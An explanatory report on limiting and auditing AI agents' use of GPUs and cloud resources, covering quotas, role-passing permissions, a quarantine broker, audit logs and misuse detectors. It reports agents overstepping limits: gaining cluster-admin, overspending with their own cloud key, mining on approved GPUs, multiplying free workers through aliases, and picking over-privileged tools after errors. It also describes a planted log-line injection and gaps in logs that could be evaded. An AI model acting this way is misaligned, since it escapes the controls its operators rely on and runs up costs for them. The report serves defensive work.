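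Podala Narasimha reports no experiments and evaluates the architecture using a chart of which layers address each of ten threats, along with four hypothetical attacks or failures. In one, a planted log line contains an instruction for the agent to shut down a payment service. The gateway should deny the request, and if the gateway fails, the admission policy should reject it. In another, the agent keeps restarting a service whose real problem is a database, until a limit on repeated changes stops it. The reasoning is plausible, but the chart is based on the author's judgment and doesn't show how often the controls would work.

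The paper proposes four sets of experiments. The first would plant malicious instructions in a test cluster and compare results with different layers turned on. The second would disable the upper layers to check that each lower one works alone. The others would measure delays and the burden on the people who approve requests. None covers GPU use.

An administrator can test the limits on the agent's share more easily. The administrator can use the agent's identity on a test cluster to submit a 16-GPU job, a job without a queue and a job without a time limit, and to try to edit the quota. All four attempts should fail if the rules described above work. Repeating the test after each upgrade would catch changed defaults, as well as rules that have drifted apart. The paper lists such drift among its remaining risks because a design with many layers produces many separate policies.

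### Idle GPUs, interrupted jobs and tired approvers

Strict quotas waste capacity. Google Cloud's *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE* describes the usual problem, in which one namespace doesn't use its full quota while another has jobs waiting. If the agent's eight GPUs sit idle for half the week and nobody can borrow them, the company loses 672 GPU-hours.

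Borrowing recovers much of that time but makes it harder for the lending team to get its GPUs back. By default, Kueue doesn't interrupt a borrower when the lender needs its quota again, so an agent's job with no time limit could keep the four borrowed GPUs indefinitely. Administrators can allow the lender to take them back, in which case Kueue first considers interrupting jobs from queues that are borrowing, then those with the lowest priority, and then those that started most recently. An interrupted training job loses all progress since its last save, so an agent that borrows GPUs should save often.

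Time limits have a similar drawback. A four-hour limit suits the small fine-tuning job described at the start, but a training run that needs two days would have to stop and restart 11 times. The administrator could allow longer runs for jobs that a person has approved.

Approval also takes time, and Podala Narasimha warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully. One way to reduce this fatigue is to require approval only when the agent asks to borrow GPUs or run a job past the normal time limit. Jobs within the team's own eight GPUs would start without approval, so the agent could still waste those GPUs.

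### When the control plane or a machine is compromised

All of these limits depend on the control plane. The roles, admission rules, quotas and Kueue queues are objects in the same cluster, so an agent that gained cluster-admin, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, could change any of them. Podala Narasimha assumes that the control plane, the machines' operating systems and the gateway are trustworthy, and doesn't claim that the proposed architecture works if an attacker takes them over.

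An agent that controls just one machine can get around a quota on a smaller scale by running programs on that machine's GPUs without requesting a pod, much like the miners that Datadog found.

Stronger isolation makes it harder for a program to get from its pod to the machine. Containers share the machine's operating system kernel, the core software that controls the hardware, so one flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, but this slows programs that use the kernel heavily. Kata Containers reduces it by giving each pod its own small virtual machine with its own kernel.

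Google's managed Kubernetes service offers gVisor and Microsoft's offers Kata, but AWS customers have to install and update either one themselves, according to Podala Narasimha. The paper doesn't discuss how well these tools work with GPUs, so a company would have to test them with its own training jobs. Isolation also doesn't limit how much a job can request, so a job in a virtual machine can hold 12 GPUs for a week as easily as one in an ordinary container.

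A separate cluster gives a firmer limit. If the agent's cluster contains only 12 GPUs, even an agent with full control of it can't use more than 12 there, provided the cluster can't add machines automatically or a limit in the cloud account stops it from growing. The agent's cluster also shouldn't hold credentials that work in other clusters, which was the weakness at Hugging Face.

The drawback is that separate clusters can't easily share unused GPUs. If a company gives the agent 12 GPUs and it needs only eight, everyone else loses the use of four, or 672 GPU-hours a week. Kueue could recover some of that time by sending jobs from one cluster to others, but the sending cluster needs credentials for the rest. An agent that took over the sending cluster might be able to reach all the others, so the company would have to keep agents' jobs off it.

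## Authorizing what an agent may use after a cloud call succeeds

A separate cluster limits how many GPUs an agent can use, but a machine rented from a cloud provider may come with its own permissions. Suppose an agent is allowed to rent one machine for $20 to read a dataset, and it does so. If the machine has a role that can launch other machines, any program the agent runs on it can launch them too. The agent then has more authority than its task needs, even though its request was approved and the machine cost the agreed price.

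### Attaching a role to a new machine

On AWS, launching a machine and giving it a role require separate permissions. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains that AWS checks the second permission, PassRole, as part of other requests. If a request to create a machine names a role, AWS refuses the request unless the caller may both create the machine and pass that role. The role must also belong to the same account and trust the service that will use it.

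The protection depends on which roles the permission covers. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns that a wildcard in place of named roles lets the caller attach any role in the account. In another AWS example, a user isn't allowed to use the company's storage service, but if she can pass a role that is allowed to, a service with that role can read the storage for her. An operator can avoid this by letting the agent pass only one role, written for the machines the agent needs.

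Google Cloud gives machines a service account instead of a role. According to *Roles for service account authentication*, attaching one requires permission to create the machine and permission to act as that service account. Some Google services did not always require the second permission, and Google Cloud acknowledges that users of those services may have gained "elevated, non-obvious permissions" as a result.

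Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources* says that, by default, customers can't attach a service account from one project to a machine in another, and that administrators can give an account more roles after attaching it. A machine that could do little harm when the agent rented it can therefore gain more access later, without any new request from the agent.

### Limits that an account's administrator can't lift

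An agent with full control of its AWS account, like the DN42 agent, can give itself permission to pass any role. A service control policy can still stop it. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a denial in such a policy holds even if the account's administrator grants a user full access. The policy can't grant permissions by itself. According to AWS, a user can do only what both the organization's policies and the account's permissions allow.

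AWS's guidance on PassRole includes a policy that stops anyone outside the security team from passing the security team's roles. An organization could write a similar policy that lets agents pass only the roles in a reserved folder. It would also have to control who creates roles in that folder, since an agent could otherwise create a powerful one there. AWS suggests requiring every role that developers create to carry a permissions boundary, which sets a maximum on what the role can do. The same rule would work for agents.

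These policies don't apply to the organization's management account, so an agent shouldn't run there. They can also lock people out of services they need, so AWS strongly recommends trying them on a few accounts first. AWS now manages the policies itself for a limited number of customers. In those customers' projects, one policy stops users from closing the account, and nobody on the customer's team can change it.

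Organization-wide policies and PassRole check each request separately. They can deny an agent a particular role, but they don't check whether the role fits the current task or take into account what else the agent already has. They also don't cover accounts and credentials the agent gets from other companies.

### Quarantine between delivery and use

Zhu and Wang proposed a more general check in September 2026. A trusted program called a broker would handle everything an agent acquires, including machines, credentials, paid services and other agents. The broker would hold each new resource until it had determined what the resource could do. The table applies the proposal's six steps to the $20 machine, in a case where the task allows read-only access but the machine comes with administrator rights.

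| Step | What the broker does | The $20 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Checks the request against the rules for the task | The rules allow one isolated, read-only machine |
| Reserve | Sets aside the money or other allowance | It reserves $20 |
| Dispatch | Sends the request to the provider | The provider creates the machine |
| Quarantine | Keeps the machine and its credentials from the agent | The agent can't use the machine yet |
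| Resolve | Reads the provider's records to find out what the machine can do | The records show administrator rights and outside network access |
| Activate | Compares those abilities, and everything else the agent holds, with the rules | It refuses, and the machine stays in quarantine |

If the machine had passed, the agent would have received a reference that works only through the broker. It would not have received the machine's credentials. The broker would then check each protected use again and issue a single-use permit. If an administrator had given the machine's role more permissions in the meantime, the earlier approval would no longer count.

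When the provider's records leave out a relevant detail, the broker assumes the most powerful possibility consistent with the evidence, or refuses if it can't determine what that is. If the provider doesn't respond in time, the broker treats the result as unknown and quarantines anything that arrives late.

An operator can build a rough version of this on AWS today, because AWS lets customers attach a role to an existing machine. The agent could launch machines without a role, and a separate program could inspect each one before attaching a suitable role. However, the agent could still use each machine's processors and network connection during the inspection.

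### Three purchases that a budget would approve

The purchase of the $20 machine passes every check, since the payment, order and receipt are valid and the agent stays within its budget. Zhu and Wang show that no rule based only on the purchase record can reliably tell a safe machine from a dangerous one, because a read-only machine and one with administrator rights can have identical records. Such a rule either approves the dangerous machine or refuses the safe one.

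The argument doesn't apply if the provider guarantees in advance what the machine can do. An agent that can pass only one read-only role can't rent a machine with an administrator role, so a well-written PassRole permission may solve the $20 case without a broker.

The other two examples are harder for ordinary permissions to handle. In one, described earlier, an agent allowed only one free worker uses four aliases to get four. No budget can catch this because the workers are free. The broker would trace the aliases to the same controller, activate the first worker and keep the other three in quarantine. This works only if the broker can link the aliases. If it can't tell who controls an account, it refuses.

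In the last example, an agent buys a service, receives a credential and gets a refund, but the credential still works. The refund restores the budget, so the agent can buy a second credential even if the rules allow only one at a time. The broker would count the first credential towards that limit until it had reliable evidence that the credential was destroyed or permanently blocked. The agent's claim that this had happened would not be enough, nor would deleting its local copy.

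A broker can also forbid combinations of permissions. For example, the rules might let an agent either read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. A check that considers each permission separately would allow both, because each is acceptable alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unresolved gaps: limiting such accumulated authority and enforcing permissions while an agent is working.

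The broker doesn't replace a budget, because a machine with exactly the right permissions can still run up a large bill.

### Tests on constructed cases

Zhu and Wang tested the broker's logic on 60 scripted sequences of events, called traces, which covered five kinds of resource. The broker accepted all 20 safe traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It stopped 25 of the unsafe traces at activation, 5 during delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use a resource it had already activated. A system that checked each resource only at activation would have missed the last 10.

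Six simpler rules, including a fixed budget, accepted all 60 traces. Zhu and Wang designed the traces to pass these rules, so the result illustrates their argument but doesn't measure how often real budget controls fail.

The people who designed the defense also tried it on 18 cases with software containers on a single computer. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. In 6 of the 16, the software refused before creating a container, and in the other 10 it created one and then blocked the unauthorized start. The designers chose the cases, so the 16 are not a random sample of attacks. Even if they were, no failures in 16 cases would be statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about 17%.

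The requests in these tests were scripted, not chosen by a model, and passed through components of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The tests were not deployments, and no cloud provider took part. The containers that the rules allowed had no network access or GPU, so the tests did not include anything like a real training job.

Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, which hold only under 11 assumptions. The most demanding is that every acquisition and every protected use passes through the broker. Their test setup excludes ordinary shell commands and direct network access, which coding agents use constantly. A broker, like budget checks on tool calls, would miss requests from an agent with its own cloud key, such as the DN42 agent. To prevent this, an operator would have to take such keys away and block the agent's direct access to the cloud interface.

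The proofs also assume that the provider's records are accurate and that nobody has compromised the broker. Zhu and Wang looked for the 39 facts the broker needs in 32 extracts from public sources, mostly specifications for agent payments, communication and tools. They checked each extract for each fact, and the fact was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks. The broker would have to get most of these facts from the provider's own records or work them out itself, so somebody would have to write and maintain a connection for each provider.

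### When an agent picks the more powerful tool

An agent can still choose among the tools and roles that a well-enforced limit allows. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models make that choice. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered six tools, all of which could complete the task. Three had narrow permissions, and three had broader access or bypassed a safeguard. The narrow tools could return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

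Six of the 11 models each chose a more powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios while a narrow one they hadn't tried was still available. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 in fewer than 10%. All of these models now have newer successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The tendency to switch to a more powerful tool after errors may last longer. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it switched to one after two narrow tools had failed.

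Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting, such as debugging a Kubernetes pod, makes powerful operations look like a legitimate response to failure. An agent that can pass two roles might similarly switch to the broader one after a launch fails, even if the cause was a temporary shortage of machines.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their overuse of powerful tools. It raised one small Qwen model's refusal rate on a test of harmful tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's rate of tool overuse also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool overuse worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's overuse rate to 27%.

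### Permissions that change with the task

One response is to lend an agent the permissions that it needs only occasionally. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent start with very few permissions and borrow others for a limited time. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. Powerful permissions use more of the budget and expire sooner, so the agent might hold permission to read for up to 60 minutes but permission to write for only 20. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses when it plans, and it can return a permission early. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden however much of the budget remains.

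In a worked example, an agent has a budget of 600 units and must fix a failing software build. It reads the code first, then borrows write access for six minutes, and returns both read and write access when it finishes, using 93 units in total. Asking for both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240. These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and nobody has yet tested the full design.

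Expiring permissions for compute would have the same weakness as the DN42 agent's expiring key, so an operator would also need to shut down any machines the agent had already launched.

The proposal also assumes that an agent will respond to the costs it sees. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by rerunning the 544 scenarios on eight models, with each tool labeled with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it for any model.

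Much of that improvement came from models delaying their use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B had the largest drop, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but it then used a powerful tool more often after trying all three narrow ones. The share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer narrow tools and retry them after an error raised that share to 51.1%.

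The original measure also omits delayed use of powerful tools. Kimi K2.5 chose one too early in 18% of scenarios but eventually used one in 87.3%. Every narrow tool in this test worked on the second try, so the powerful ones were never necessary, although an agent that had just received three errors had no way to determine that.

### Unfinished work, delay and the burden on users

An agent that avoids powerful tools may leave tasks unfinished. In the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. With an overnight training job, this could waste the night, but that is still better than giving an agent administrator rights it doesn't need. The instruction to retry narrow tools raised its completion rate to 32% without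 making it use powerful tools more often.

A broker that refuses whenever information is missing would probably also reject some legitimate machines. The 20 safe traces can't show how often this would happen, because Zhu and Wang supplied all the information the broker needed. Refusals could delay customers and also cost them money, since they may have to pay for a machine while it is quarantined.

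The broker's own calculations add little delay. A complete trace took about 2 milliseconds at the median and 3.6 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These times exclude storage, network traffic and the provider's response. A real broker would also have to query the provider at least twice before activating a machine.

Asking a person to decide can lead to approval fatigue. The elastic privilege proposal cites a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that most of the interruptions changed nothing, though it doesn't prove that users were careless, since many of the requests may have deserved approval. The proposal would combine related requests so that people see fewer prompts. In its example of an agent following a malicious instruction, the owner sees one request for access to 22 private code repositories, which is easier to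 recognize as suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

For an agent that only rents machines from one provider, a single permitted role and an organization-wide policy protecting the other roles offer most of the benefit with few drawbacks. These controls rely on checks the provider already makes, add no prompts, and rarely block legitimate requests if the role fits the work. A broker is easier to justify when agents acquire many kinds of resources from several companies, because no single provider can see everything an agent holds.

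## Audit logs and detection of unauthorized compute

An agent can get past roles, quotas and brokers by using approved GPUs for another purpose or by sending requests with another identity's credential. To detect this, an organization has to rely on records from its clusters, cloud accounts and agents. Several of these records are not collected by default, and no single one shows who requested the compute, who approved it and what ran on it.

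### What each record shows

The Kubernetes audit log records requests to the control plane. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes four levels of detail, which an administrator can set separately for different kinds of request. "None" records nothing. "Metadata" records who sent the request, when, the action requested, and the object it applied to. "Request" adds the body of the request, and "RequestResponse" adds the reply as well. A pod's GPU count is in the body, so at the Metadata level an administrator can see that an agent created a pod but not how many GPUs the agent requested.

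The logged request body can also differ from the object the cluster creates. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the log keeps the request as it arrived, before admission control. If an admission rule cut a request from 12 GPUs to 8, the logged request would still contain 12. The RequestResponse level also logs the reply, which contains the object after any changes, so it is the safest level for pods and jobs. Using this level for everything would take more memory and storage, and would copy secrets into the log.

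Kubernetes writes no audit log until an administrator supplies an audit policy. On EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, the customer must turn on each type of control plane log, including the audit and scheduler logs. AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs* says entries then arrive within a few minutes, on a "best effort" basis. EKS records only the metadata of any request that its more specific rules don't cover, according to AWS's *Auditing and logging*. A company that uses Kueue should check whether changes to its queues are recorded this way, because the log would then show that somebody changed a queue but not the new quota.

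Kubernetes can also lose audit events. When it sends them to an outside service, it buffers up to 10,000 by default and drops events if they arrive too fast. Administrators can monitor how many events are dropped. They can also choose a strict mode in which a request fails if Kubernetes can't log its arrival, but then a logging fault could stop legitimate work.

AWS's equivalent for cloud accounts is CloudTrail. *How CloudTrail works* explains that every account automatically gets a searchable 90-day history of management events, such as machine launches and role changes, in each region. To keep records longer, the customer has to set up a "trail" or another data store. Amazon's $1.8 million overrun went unnoticed for five months, so a 90-day history would not have covered its start. CloudTrail delivers a trail's records about five minutes after a request on average, but AWS does not guarantee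 that timing.

By default, CloudTrail trails leave out data events, which cover operations inside a resource, such as reading a stored file. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* also warns that log files don't list events in chronological order, so an investigator has to sort them.

An agent's request often triggers further requests that are logged under a different identity. If an agent submits a Kubernetes job, a Kubernetes component creates the job's pods, and the audit log lists that component as their creator. When someone creates a CloudFormation stack, CloudFormation sends its own requests to launch machines. CloudTrail marks requests that an AWS service makes on a user's behalf. An investigator would have had to use those marks to trace the DN42 agent's machines back to the agent's original request.

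The table compares these two logs with the other records an organization may have.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | Who requested a pod, role or quota change, and whether the request succeeded | What the pod computed |
| Cloud activity log | Machine launches, new roles and the regions involved | What the machines computed |
| Scheduler records | Which machine each job ran on, and when | Programs that start without going through the scheduler |
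| Billing records | The cost of everything in the account, including forgotten machines | Recent use, because charges can take a day to appear |
| Network flow records | Which addresses a workload contacted, when, and how much data it sent | Work that needs no outside connection |
| GPU telemetry | Each chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and activity | Who started the program and whether anyone approved it |
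| Agent's tool-call log | The task, the tools the agent used and the commands it sent | What a program did after the agent started it |

GPU measurements, job records and audit logs are most useful together. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) matched GPU measurements to 75,703 jobs that ran on the Perlmutter supercomputer in one month. The same matching would let a security team trace an oddly behaving GPU to the job using it, and then to the job's request in the audit log.

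### Tying a request to an agent, a run and a person

Suppose an eight-GPU job starts at 2 a.m. and nobody recognizes it. If ten agents share one service account, much as OpenAI's workloads shared a credential, an investigator can use the audit log only to narrow the source to those ten agents and all their tasks. If each agent has its own account, the investigator can identify the agent, but it may work on dozens of tasks in a day. Giving each run its own identity, or having trusted software attach a run number to every job, would let the investigator trace the job to the right task.

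The investigator also needs to know who authorized the run. Podala Narasimha suggests using Kubernetes' impersonation feature, which lets an agent send a request on a named person's behalf. Kubernetes then checks that person's permissions, and the audit log records both identities. An agent that could impersonate anyone could act as an administrator, so a rule must list the people it may impersonate. Podala Narasimha also recommends a single trace that connects the person's request, the model's calls, the tool calls, the resulting control plane requests and any approval.

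Surapani and colleagues set a broader standard, under which people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Their review found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

Some details in a Kubernetes audit entry are weak evidence because the sender of the request can control them. One is the user agent, the sending program's description of itself, which the Kubernetes documentation warns administrators not to trust. The sender can also set every network address listed in the entry except the last.

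Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, points out in discussing the Hugging Face intrusion that an intruder's actions inside a legitimate worker can also appear under the worker's own service account. Giving each run its own identity helps here too. If a run ended at midnight and its credential is used for a request at 2 a.m., something is wrong, whatever the request is for.

Audit logs don't help detect unauthorized compute if the agent can edit them. Kubernetes can write its audit log to a file on the control plane's machine or send it to an outside service. The outside copy is safer, since an agent that takes over the cluster might reach the local file. On AWS, a company can create a CloudTrail trail for its whole organization. Member accounts can see the trail but can't change or delete it, and by default they can't open its log files. CloudTrail can also check whether anyone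 has altered a log file since it was delivered, and AWS can deliver logs to log groups it describes as immutable.

The tool-call log needs the most care because the software that runs the agent often writes it. A gateway outside the agent's control should keep its own copy.

### Accounting for 512 GPUs

An organization can look for unauthorized compute by comparing what is in use with what somebody approved, without knowing what any program does. Suppose a scheduler has allocated 512 GPUs and approved jobs account for 504, leaving eight unexplained. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, those eight cost $576 (8 × 24 × $3) if nobody notices for 24 hours, but only $2 if an automatic comparison finds them after five minutes.

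Most gaps like this have ordinary explanations. A job may have finished without releasing its GPUs, an engineer may be debugging something by hand, or someone may have typed the wrong number into an approval. The administrator finds the pods that hold the eight GPUs, uses the audit log to trace them to a run and a person, and asks that person about them. The list of approved jobs has to come from a system the agent can't edit, because if the agent wrote both the job and its approval, the two would always match.

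A count taken once a day misses a job that uses eight GPUs for four hours in the afternoon. Adding up GPU-hours catches it in principle, because the job adds 32 GPU-hours to the day's total. But 512 GPUs provide 12,288 GPU-hours a day, so the extra use is about 0.3% of the total, and a 1% error in the approval records would hide it. Comparing usage with approvals works better for one team at a time. In a namespace with 12 GPUs, the same job would be 11% of the day's capacity.

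The scheduler's records can also be compared with the cloud bill and GPU telemetry. If the bill lists machines that the scheduler doesn't know about, an agent may have rented them outside the cluster. If telemetry shows activity on a GPU that the scheduler lists as free, a program is probably running there without a pod. Low activity on an allocated GPU is too common to be much evidence of misuse. On the National Research Platform, a Kubernetes cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs that universities share, average GPU utilization was 21%, and it rose to 31% after the platform introduced reservations for one popular model (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025, *The National Research Platform*).

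Comparing totals would not have caught ROME's mining, because the GPUs belonged to an approved training run.

### What detectors can recognize

To find misuse inside an approved job, a detector has to infer what a program is doing from its side effects. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector trained to tell from nine routine GPU measurements, such as power draw and memory use, whether a chip is training a model. The other recent detectors look for cryptocurrency mining. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) searches encrypted network traffic for it, and *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) compared six standard methods in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*.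 They used general records of network attacks because they knew of no public dataset of cryptojacking in the cloud.

| Study | Test data | Share detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models | 98.9% of training | 3.06% of other workloads |
| Shi and colleagues | 28,074 encrypted connections, 150 of them mining | 88% of mining connections | 3.85% of other connections, before a second check |
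| Park and colleagues | Machines running 123 malware samples, and clean machines | About 95% of infected machines | 2.4% to 3.8% of clean machines |
| Chakravorty and Elsayed (tree-based methods) | 107,386 records of smart-device traffic | 96.6% of attacks | 3.8% of normal traffic |

Rahman and Tajdari's detector has an overall accuracy of 98.2% and needs no access to a customer's code or data. It was also more than 99% accurate on GPU models left out of its training data. But it detects training of any kind, approved or not. It would be valuable where a company rents GPUs only to serve a chatbot, since any training there would be suspicious. On the 512-GPU training cluster, it would flag nearly every job. It also depends on the operator collecting measurements in a way that a program on the machine can't alter.

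The mining detectors have a similar limit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish a researcher who has permission to mine from anyone else. The classifier also did less well on a campus network, where it missed 18 of the 150 mining connections in six hours of traffic, than on a laboratory test set with similar amounts of mining and normal traffic, where it found 99% of the mining.

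Park and colleagues trained their detector on the first 168 seconds of each program's activity and tested it on slightly later activity from the same programs. The results therefore don't show how well it would detect a miner that wasn't in its training data. The harmless examples were web servers and databases, which behave very differently from a training job.

Test design can greatly change how accurate a detector appears. In one dataset used by Chakravorty and Elsayed, the attacks took place in blocks of time, so a model could identify them from the timestamp alone. With the timestamp and other identifying details included, one method was 99.996% accurate. After Chakravorty and Elsayed cut the data down to five features of the traffic itself, fewer than half of that method's alerts were correct. On a second dataset, accuracy was above 99.5% when the test contained familiar types of attack,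 and between 77% and 80% when it included new ones. An agent's unauthorized job would probably also be new to the detector.

Results are weaker still for problems with a less clear signature than mining. *eACGM* (2025) describes a monitoring system for machine learning that looks for anomalies in GPU measurements. It was 65% accurate in a test that simulated several processes competing for the same GPUs. That test is closer than the mining studies to the case of an agent running extra work on GPUs already in use.

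Detectors work better when they combine measurements. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared six workloads on one Nvidia L40S GPU. Training and an attack that hammers the chip's memory both showed 100% utilization, but training drew 349 watts and the attack drew 237, so power draw distinguished them. The GPU had no other users, and readings from a busy shared cluster would be noisier.

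### One bad job in 10,000

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if unauthorized jobs are rare. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day and one is unauthorized. A detector that catches 99% of unauthorized jobs and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones will probably catch the unauthorized job, but it will also flag about 100 legitimate ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend about 17 hours a day checking alerts.

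In general, if a share *p* of jobs is unauthorized, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, this is just under 1%.

In the published tests, too, the target activity was rare and most alerts were false. In Chakravorty and Elsayed's smart-device data, 2.8% of the test records were attacks, and about 57% of the alerts from tree-based methods were false. On the campus network that Shi and colleagues monitored, only 0.5% of connections were mining. At that level, a false-alarm rate of 3.85% means about 1,075 false alarms and 132 correct ones, so 89% of the alerts were false.

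Shi and colleagues added a second check that removed all the false alarms in the campus test. Their system contacts each suspicious address to see whether it responds like a mining pool, a service that coordinates miners. Unauthorized training may leave no outside address to check.

The approval records can help in a similar way. Suppose the organization runs the detector only on jobs that have no matching approval, and one in 20 of those is actually unauthorized. About 84% of the same detector's alerts would then be correct. But this skips approved jobs, including any in which an agent is misusing its own GPUs. For approved jobs, the organization could compare the type of work in the approval with the type the detector reports, and accept more false alarms on the most expensive ones.

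Administrators of the National Research Platform wanted to catch people who mined cryptocurrency through poorly secured user services. They first relied on alerts about overloaded machines, but Weitzel and colleagues report that legitimate work often triggered these alerts. The platform switched to Falco, an open-source tool that records which commands a program runs, along with its container image and namespace, and compares them with rules. Weitzel and colleagues say this made it much easier to identify miners quickly, but they give no false-alarm figures.

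### Warnings from the control plane

Some actions are so far outside an agent's job that a simple rule can catch them with few false alarms. The training agent on the shared cluster never needs to create a role, change a quota or start a privileged pod. If a request to do any of these comes from its identity, someone should look, even if Kubernetes denied the request. In a cloud account, the equivalents include creating a role, requesting a higher quota, launching a GPU machine for the first time, and launching a machine in a region the company doesn't use. A trail that covers only one region would miss a launch in another, so AWS recommends trails that cover every region the account has enabled.

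CloudTrail Insights can also compare an account's rate of requests and errors with its normal pattern. An agent that repeatedly deploys the same template might stand out. Insights costs extra and is off by default. Customers should turn it on before giving an agent access, because the first results can take up to 36 hours.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic matched its detection rules to the steps that Hugging Face and OpenAI had made public. For the control plane, it lists 17 rules for Kubernetes audit logs and 5 for AWS activity logs. They cover privileged pods, pods with access to a machine's files or processes, unusual reads of secrets, new service account tokens, refused requests, and AWS credentials used from new locations. The OpenAI agents did most of these things, so the rules would have had many events to match.

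Elastic doesn't claim that the rules cover everything the agents tried. It replayed the intrusion through its alert-grouping product using made-up data based on public reports, so the exercise doesn't show how many alerts the real attack would have triggered or how many false alerts to expect in a normal week. Five of the 17 Kubernetes rules look for an unusual or suspicious user agent, which administrators shouldn't trust, according to Kubernetes guidance. An unusual user agent is still a useful clue, but a request with an ordinary one may also be malicious.

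A more important gap here is that none of the 22 rules covers quotas, GPU counts or the number of machines. The rules would help catch an agent that is taking over identities and clusters, but they would miss one that used valid permissions to rent too much compute, as the DN42 agent did. An organization would have to write its own rules to detect that.

Elastic also relays signs that an intruder may be an AI agent, such as repeating a step that has already worked, following a skilled move with a malformed command, or mentioning a test it is trying to solve. Elastic recommends using these signs only as context for stronger evidence. They would be even less useful for monitoring a company's own agents, which may repeat steps and make mistakes during legitimate work.

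### Who can stop a workload, and how fast

The time needed to stop a workload is the sum of several delays. If a log entry takes five minutes to arrive, a comparison runs every five minutes, and a person needs 15 minutes to respond, an unauthorized job may run for 25 minutes. On eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, that would cost $10. The 2025 AWS miners started within ten minutes, so only a check on the request itself could have prevented them from starting.

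Automatic shutdown is faster but can be expensive when it is wrong. If a detector mistakenly shuts down a training job that uses 504 GPUs and last saved its progress an hour ago, the company loses 504 GPU-hours, or $1,512. Eight unauthorized GPUs would take 63 hours to cost as much. If one job in 10,000 is unauthorized, a detector that shut down every job it flagged would stop about 100 legitimate jobs for each unauthorized one.

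How much to automate should depend on the evidence and on how easily staff can undo the action. If an agent's identity tries to create a privileged pod or change a role, the system can suspend that identity immediately, because staff can easily restore it later. The system can also stop a small unapproved job automatically after a short warning to its owner. If a detector flags a large approved job, a person should decide what to do.

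CryptoGuard can kill a program, or it can block the program's network traffic or certain system calls while leaving it in place so that administrators can study what it was doing. Before killing a program, CryptoGuard looks for further evidence, such as an entry in the machine's list of scheduled tasks that would restart the miner. An agent's unauthorized job probably wouldn't have such an entry, so an organization would need different evidence, most obviously a missing approval.

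Of the 123 malware samples that Park and colleagues tested, 40 had set themselves to restart regularly, so killing the program alone would not have been enough. Kubernetes also normally replaces a deleted pod that belongs to a Deployment. A responder therefore has to stop the Deployment or job, and suspend the identity that created it so that the agent can't submit another.

The person on call needs clear authority to stop a job without asking its owner, who may be asleep or may believe the work is harmless. At OpenAI in June 2026, responders traced an alert to its source and still let the test continue. A person who has seen the evidence should decide whether to restart the job, and the agent should never make that decision. The owner also needs a way to challenge a mistaken stop, especially if a deadline depends on the job.

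An organization can find out how long it takes to detect and stop an unauthorized job by running a drill. An administrator starts a harmless job without approval, at night or on a weekend, and measures the time until someone stops it.
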